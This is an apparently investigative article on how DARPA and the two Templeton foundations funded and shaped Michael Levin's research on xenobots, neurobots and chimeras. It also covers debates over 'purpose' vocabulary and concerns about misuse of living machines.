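No answer about the legs has appeared. Ahead of a conference in January 2024, Newswise described preliminary work by Vasilios Nanos, one of Levin's doctoral students. He grafted developing axolotl tails onto tadpoles and found that nerves, veins and immune cells from the two species intertwined. The account doesn't mention legs or name a funder. The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the legs of a "frogolotl" as an example of something nobody can predict from the two genomes.

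Even a clear result would not settle much by itself, because there are only two obvious outcomes and the project summary does not specify which one a purpose-driven model predicts. To pass a fair test, that model would need to predict the results in advance, preferably for many chimeras with different mixtures of cells, and do so more accurately than a model that makes no use of goals.

JTF money did support a different kind of synthetic organism. *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges support from JTF and the US Department of Defense. The researchers placed clumps of future nerve cells inside frog skin tissue as it closed into a ball. The cells became working neurons and sent branches towards the surface, where the beating cilia are. The resulting "neurobots" were larger than versions without neurons. Implanting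 cells that had not been prepared to become neurons did not increase the size, so the added material alone does not explain the difference.

The researchers filmed 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary ones for half an hour each. The neurobots tended to be more active and move in more complex ways. But no two grew the same network, and the team could not record the same sequence of neural activity and movement often enough to link the two. The study shows that frog neurons can organize themselves in a body that did not evolve, which was one of the JTF project's themes. The researchers did not measure goals or learning.

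### Do words like "learning" and "purpose" add anything?

A sceptic can accept every result above and still object to words such as "memory". In the four-gene network, M is a switch that stays on, which fully explains the behaviour. The John Templeton Foundation notes, in describing another of its projects about purpose, that many people consider such language "at best heuristic, and at worst egregious errors". Biswas and colleagues concede that self-sustaining feedback loops may explain the simpler memories, but reply that an electronic latch works the same way and engineers still call it memory.

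More broadly, Levin treats memory, goals and intelligence as ways of viewing a system. He argues that scientists should judge these terms by how well they help an observer predict the system, control it and think of new experiments. The Levin Lab compares the charge of a category error with the old belief that objects on Earth and in the sky could not obey the same laws. Experiments changed those categories, and Levin expects experiments to change the boundaries of cognition too.

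This is a reasonable standard, and the GRN work partly meets it. Someone who thinks of a network as trainable will try pairing stimuli, while someone who thinks of it as a machine is more likely to look for a part to replace. But a mathematician studying the network's stable states could find the same sequence of stimuli without mentioning learning. In that case, the vocabulary of learning would be useful for guiding the search but would be weak evidence about what the cell is.

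"Goal" is a harder case because Levin applies it so widely. He says that even a bowling ball has a tiny goal, since an engineer can rely on it to roll downhill unaided. With a scale that starts so low, saying that an embryo has goals means little. How much a particular goal helps someone predict what the embryo will do matters more.

The laboratory's best example so far comes from bioelectricity. The laboratory reports that it can produce the same anatomical change through many different ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into and out of cells, as long as the voltage is right. Someone who knew only the chemistry of one channel would not have guessed that the others would work. This is good evidence for describing tissue at a higher level than its molecules, the approach proposed in grant 0273. But voltage is an ordinary physical quantity, and a biologist can use it to predict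 anatomy without assuming that the tissue has goals.

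## Did the funders set the research agenda, or did they back ideas Levin already had?

A funder can influence research without giving orders. If it drew the scientist towards a new idea, the idea should date from after the funding. If it held the scientist to an agreed plan, the work should have stayed within what the funder agreed to support. If it led the scientist to describe old work in new terms, the stated question should have changed from one funder to the next.

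Levin seems to have had most of his main ideas before he received the grants that paid for them, and no funder seems to have held him closely to a plan. The wording of his questions changed with the funder, most clearly with the John Templeton Foundation. DARPA influenced the research in a different way, because its programme paid for the collaboration that produced the first xenobots.

### Which ideas came before the money?

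The idea that tissue remembers a target shape is the easiest to put a date on. Levin told Grow in 2020 that his group had needed "a good 15 years" to understand how planarian flatworms store the number of heads they should have as an electrical pattern. A brief drug treatment can rewrite the pattern. Pieces cut from the worm then regrow with two heads, and they do so again after later cuts, although their DNA is normal. By this account the work began around 2005, more than ten years before the first known TWCF grant.

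His claim that such tissue has a form of cognition is harder to date. In 2016, Levin and the plant biologist František Baluška published a paper on cognition without a head, before DARPA announced L2M and before JTF's grant to study purpose. But TWCF's first grant had started in January 2016, so the paper cannot show that Levin held the view before TWCF supported him.

On the Levin Lab website, Levin says of his plan, "This is what I had in mind from day 1." He explains that his answers to common questions have changed since 2012 because he published only what his results could support at the time. This is a recollection, though, and the same page describes the laboratory's views as constantly evolving.

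The titles of two early awards offer some independent support for the view that the ideas were Levin's. A January 2016 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) concerned "read-write" information in biology. Two months later, Allen announced a center whose name Tufts gives as "Reading and Writing the Morphogenetic Code". The simplest explanation for the shared metaphor is that Levin brought it to both funders. TWCF's description of its 2019 grant on nested intelligences also credits Levin with the hypothesis that intelligence exists at many levels within an organism.

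After the first grant, it becomes difficult to tell which ideas came before the funding. The Templeton World Charity Foundation based its 2018 award partly on Hoel's theory and on earlier bioelectricity research by Levin and the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo. The foundation cites a 2017 publication by Levin, and its first grant ran until August of that year. It may therefore have helped pay for the ideas it later chose to extend.

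DARPA chose the Tufts team in May 2018, before xenobots existed, while the two Templeton charities began paying for research on xenobots after they had been created. Later in 2018, Levin presented cognition outside the brain as an "untapped frontier" for AI and asked for collaborators in *What Bodies Think About*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers. He trained in computer science, so his interest in AI probably predates L2M, but the slides came too late to prove it.

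### Did the work follow the funded plan?

The DARPA-funded team had planned to build robots that adapt as regenerating animals do, but it ended up making living robots. The change came from inside the team. Bongard told Scientific American that Blackiston built the first living version without telling his colleagues.

DARPA evidently tolerated the change, since the researchers still acknowledged the same agreement in November 2021. The size of the departure depends on how one reads DARPA's 2018 goal of robots that alter "their structure and function on the fly" to suit their surroundings. Xenobots close their wounds, but Kriegman, in his part of the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, compared this healing to sticky particles adhering blindly. Xenobots also have no known way to steer by sensation, so they fit the part of the goal about structure much better than the part about adapting.

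DARPA had more influence earlier, when it decided to include biologists in a machine-learning programme. When it announced L2M, DARPA (2017) traced the biological half of the programme to Siegelmann's "longstanding interest in biological learning mechanisms". Another manager might have designed a programme with no place for a laboratory that studies regeneration.

The Templeton projects kept to their subjects, although their known outputs lean towards theory and simulation rather than the promised experiments. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) also seems to have been flexible about its own rules. Its call for research on non-human intelligence, *The Brilliance of the Living World*, excludes "conditioned response or mechanistic models of animal cognition". Yet TWCF's largest award to Levin went to a project on whether gene networks can learn, and conditioning is central to the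 simulations behind it. The rule may not have applied, since gene networks are not animals and TWCF filed the grant under a different heading. Even so, a foundation determined to steer Levin away from mechanism would be unlikely to choose this project.

### How did the question change with the funder?

The published descriptions of xenobots and the projects around them differ a good deal.

| Funder | What the researchers would make or study | Main question |
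|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2018 | Flexible robots based on regeneration | How can a machine change its structure and function to suit a new environment? |
| JTF contest entry, 2020 | "Synthetic living machines" made from unmodified cells | How do goals arise in a new body without genetic change? |
| TWCF grant, 2021 | Xenobots | How do many cells form one mind with its own memories and goals? |
| JTF grant, 2021 | New organisms that mix cells from several species | Does a "purpose-driven approach" predict and control living things better? |

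DARPA wrote its description before anyone had made a xenobot, so it describes the project that led to xenobots, not the organisms themselves. The Templeton descriptions are easier to compare. Both grant titles contain the phrase "Synthetic Living Machines", followed by the "emergence" of "New Collective Minds" in the TWCF title and of "Purpose" in the JTF title.

The funders' published summaries continue the pattern. The John Templeton Foundation's uses "purpose" six times without mentioning minds, while the Templeton World Charity Foundation's discusses minds and intelligence without using the word "purpose". The scientific idea is almost the same in both: researchers put cells into a body that evolution never shaped, then look for goals that belong to the whole group.

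Levin's definitions suggest that "purpose" was the John Templeton Foundation's word more than his. In the glossary on the Levin Lab website, he distinguishes a "goal" from a "purpose", which he reserves for agents that can think about having goals. By that definition, a regenerating flatworm would have a goal but no purpose. Yet in a 2020 entry published by the foundation, Levin called the rebuilding of a body "one clear example of purpose in biology". He promised a "quantitative theory of purpose" based on the electrical patterns in flatworms, which his laboratory had by then studied for about 15 years. The glossary is undated, so he may have drawn the distinction later, but the mismatch is still the clearest sign that a funder affected how he described his work.

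Some of the variation comes from the scientists rather than the funders. Xenobots were a joint project with roboticists, whereas Levin directed the Templeton grants. In the Scientific American video, Bongard calls xenobots new scientific instruments, Kriegman wants to give them sensors, and Levin asks how small parts work together to make a larger mind. Levin also didn't always choose the wording. DARPA wrote its own announcement, while Levin's contest entries are in the first person.

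Kriegman was frank about adjusting the message to the audience. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, he wrote that with journalists and funding agencies it is "helpful to articulate a compelling purpose". He added that the team had described future xenobots that fight cancer and clean up the environment. The Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms (ICDO), which Levin and Bongard lead, also lists inspecting and repairing machines on land and in water among its goals.

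Most scientists who apply for grants do something similar. It matters more if the new wording leads to a different experiment. JTF's frog-salamander chimera may be such a case, because it was proposed as a test of the idea of purpose. But Levin also uses the chimera to argue that genomes alone do not predict anatomy. That argument does not depend on the idea of purpose, so he could well have wanted to make it anyway.

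### Did winning JTF's Ideas Challenge lead to the grant?

The John Templeton Foundation (JTF) steers research mainly by publishing questions and inviting answers. Its *Templeton Ideas Challenge* (2020) asked for one-page ideas that could advance the study of goal-directed phenomena in nature, and offered fifty awards of $1,000. JTF received over 250 ideas and announced the winners on 3 December 2020, almost eleven months after the first xenobot paper.

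The John Templeton Foundation's *Ideas Challenge Winners* (2020) lists Levin in two tracks, Development and Models. The judges did not know the applicants' names, which should have reduced the effect of his reputation, but a proposal to build living machines from cells would have been easy to recognise as his in 2020.

For the Models track, the John Templeton Foundation wanted simple systems in which to study purposiveness or agency, much as geneticists study bacteria and worms. It suggested viruses and even heat-seeking missiles, and asked what researchers could learn by trying to engineer purposiveness. It excluded theories about what purposiveness is. Levin's entry, which the foundation published, closely fits this call. He took up the foundation's question and offered organisms he already had, made from ordinary cells, as a "new model system" to show how goals arise in a body with no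 history of natural selection.

The John Templeton Foundation (JTF) said it would support some of the winners through later grants. It also ran a separate competition, described in its *Science of Purpose Funding Initiative*, with over $20 million for five years. Ideas Challenge entrants could apply. Full proposals were due by 1 February 2021 and decisions by 21 June. Tufts University's *Major Grants & Fellowship and Grant Institutions* lists Levin's JTF award in the 2021–22 financial year, which fits this timetable.

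At least one other winner seems to have followed a similar path. Ben Allen, a mathematical biologist at Emmanuel College, won in the Models track with a proposal about how natural selection produces purposeful cooperation. JTF later funded his work on that subject as part of a larger project.

Given the order of events, Levin's win and his grant are probably linked, but JTF has not published a statement confirming this. The winning entry did not mention combining species, which became central to the funded project. The contest may have helped him get his ideas considered, but he still had to write a much fuller proposal.

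### What did TWCF want, and who runs its hubs?

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) began its Diverse Intelligences priority in 2016, the year of its first known grant to Levin. The initiative's stated aims are to map the forms of intelligence in nature, to nourish human intelligence (including moral and spiritual kinds), and to encourage good uses of AI. Levin's projects fit the first aim best.

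The Templeton World Charity Foundation's call for research on the living world is even closer to Levin's interests. The foundation asks researchers to look for intelligence at unfamiliar scales and to explore whether synthetic life could acquire it. The call is undated, so it may have drawn Levin to these subjects, or it may partly reflect work that he and other grantees were already doing. The foundation also invites studies of awe and worship in animals, but the summary of Levin's xenobot grant contains nothing of that kind.

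Another Templeton World Charity Foundation project uses xenobots for a different purpose, to study individual and collective problem-solving alongside research on humans and AI. The foundation describes xenobots as the simplest biological case in the study, which is meant to help people design better organisations and better ways of working with AI.

The priority is nearing the end of its active grantmaking. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025) announced nearly $2.8 million for hubs to sustain the field. That total is less than TWCF's largest award to Levin. The Princeton hub will compare human and artificial minds. Macquarie University's hub will study subjects including the evolution of cognition, and the University of St Andrews, working with Indiana University, will study plants, swarms and other distributed systems.

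The announcement does not name Levin or Tufts, and his center has no known role in the hubs. Members of his laboratory could still take part, since St Andrews plans to spend half of its initial money on seed grants for early-career researchers and international partnerships.

### Does Templeton money tilt science towards religion?

John Templeton, the investor behind both charities, valued science mainly for what it might contribute to religion, although he encouraged many views of how the two fit together. Some scientists distrust the charities for this reason. According to Wikipedia's article on the John Templeton Foundation, the biologist Jerry Coyne told the science writer Mitchell Waldrop that the foundation aims to use the prestige of science to validate religion. Other scientists, including the foundation grantees John Cacioppo and Anthony Aguirre, said they had never felt pressured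 to reach conclusions friendly to religion.

The grantees' reply addresses pressure on results, but a foundation can also shape science by choosing which subjects to fund. JTF does not need to pressure anyone if it offers $20 million to people who already want to study purpose. It has been open about its own interest in the subject, asking potential applicants whether it is "time to resuscitate purposiveness in biology".

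Alan Love, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, leads a $14.5 million John Templeton Foundation project on agency and purpose that includes 24 smaller projects. In an interview with the foundation, he said that many biologists dislike talk of purpose because evolution has no foresight. Teeth are useful for chewing, but nothing planned them for that use. Love replied that biologists' preferred word, "function", raises many of the same problems. He also said that his researchers openly disagree with one another, that outsiders will criticise the work while it is under way, and that an independent team is studying whether the project succeeds.

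These protections against groupthink are sensible, but everyone involved is still working on a subject that JTF chose, and the protections apply to Love's project, not Levin's. A better reply in Levin's case is that Allen, DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded closely related work without stating any interest in spirituality. Templeton's religious interests therefore cannot explain why the laboratory's research exists, though they may help explain why some of it is about "purpose".

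The known criticism of Levin's own laboratory is mostly about its vocabulary and publicity. Blackiston came closest to connecting this with money when he wrote, in his essay with colleagues, that scientists who work closely with the press have a potential conflict of interest because they are "both producing and selling the product". He added that publicity has become more valuable as private funding grows more common, but he did not mention Templeton.

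### Does military money make living machines more dangerous?

DARPA's biology programmes drew suspicion before xenobots existed. One of them, Insect Allies, aimed to use insects to deliver genetically modified viruses to crops. Olena reported in *Questions Raised About DARPA-Funded Crop Program* that critics writing in *Science* feared someone could turn the technology into a biological weapon. They said they were not accusing DARPA of doing so, but worried about how the work might look.

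DARPA has presented its interest in synthetic biology as more ordinary. BuzzFeed News' *The Pentagon Is Putting Big Money Into Synthetic Biology* reported that Arati Prabhakar, then the agency's director, expected it mainly to produce better materials. In 2010 DARPA asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice on the ethics of such work. The academy recommended checking regularly for dangerous consequences and keeping the public informed.

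Other writers have suggested that xenobots could be misused. The Conversation's *Not bot, not beast* warned in 2020 that people could use them to "hijack life functions", and Bioethics Today's *Living robots* mentions warfare and assassination. After the self-replication study, The Conversation's *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* pointed out that UN treaties already ban hostile uses, and that xenobots are short-lived and replicate for only a few generations. These articles discuss what someone might do with the technology later, and they aren't evidence that DARPA wanted a weapon from the Tufts team, whose stated task was to make robots more adaptable.

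The bioethicist Carolyn Neuhaus, who was not part of the team, told Scientific American she found it hard to see xenobots as morally different from other tissue in a dish. She thought much of the public's fear came from uncertainty about what xenobots are, though she agreed that researchers should always keep misuse in mind.

Levin argues that xenobots are easier to contain than engineered bacteria or viruses because they survive only in particular conditions, break down quickly and need people to make them. He also thinks critics should consider the harm of not doing research that might help patients. Kriegman considers the simulations' carbon footprint the most pressing ethical concern.

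The researchers are more cautious about future versions. In *Applications and ethics of computer-designed organisms* (2020), Levin, Bongard and Lunshof warned that biobots able to spread on their own would enter food chains unprepared for them, and that longer-lived ones would need a kill switch. Levin's argument that xenobots are safe also depends partly on how slowly people make them by hand, but Bongard hopes to replace Blackiston with a facility that can produce millions.
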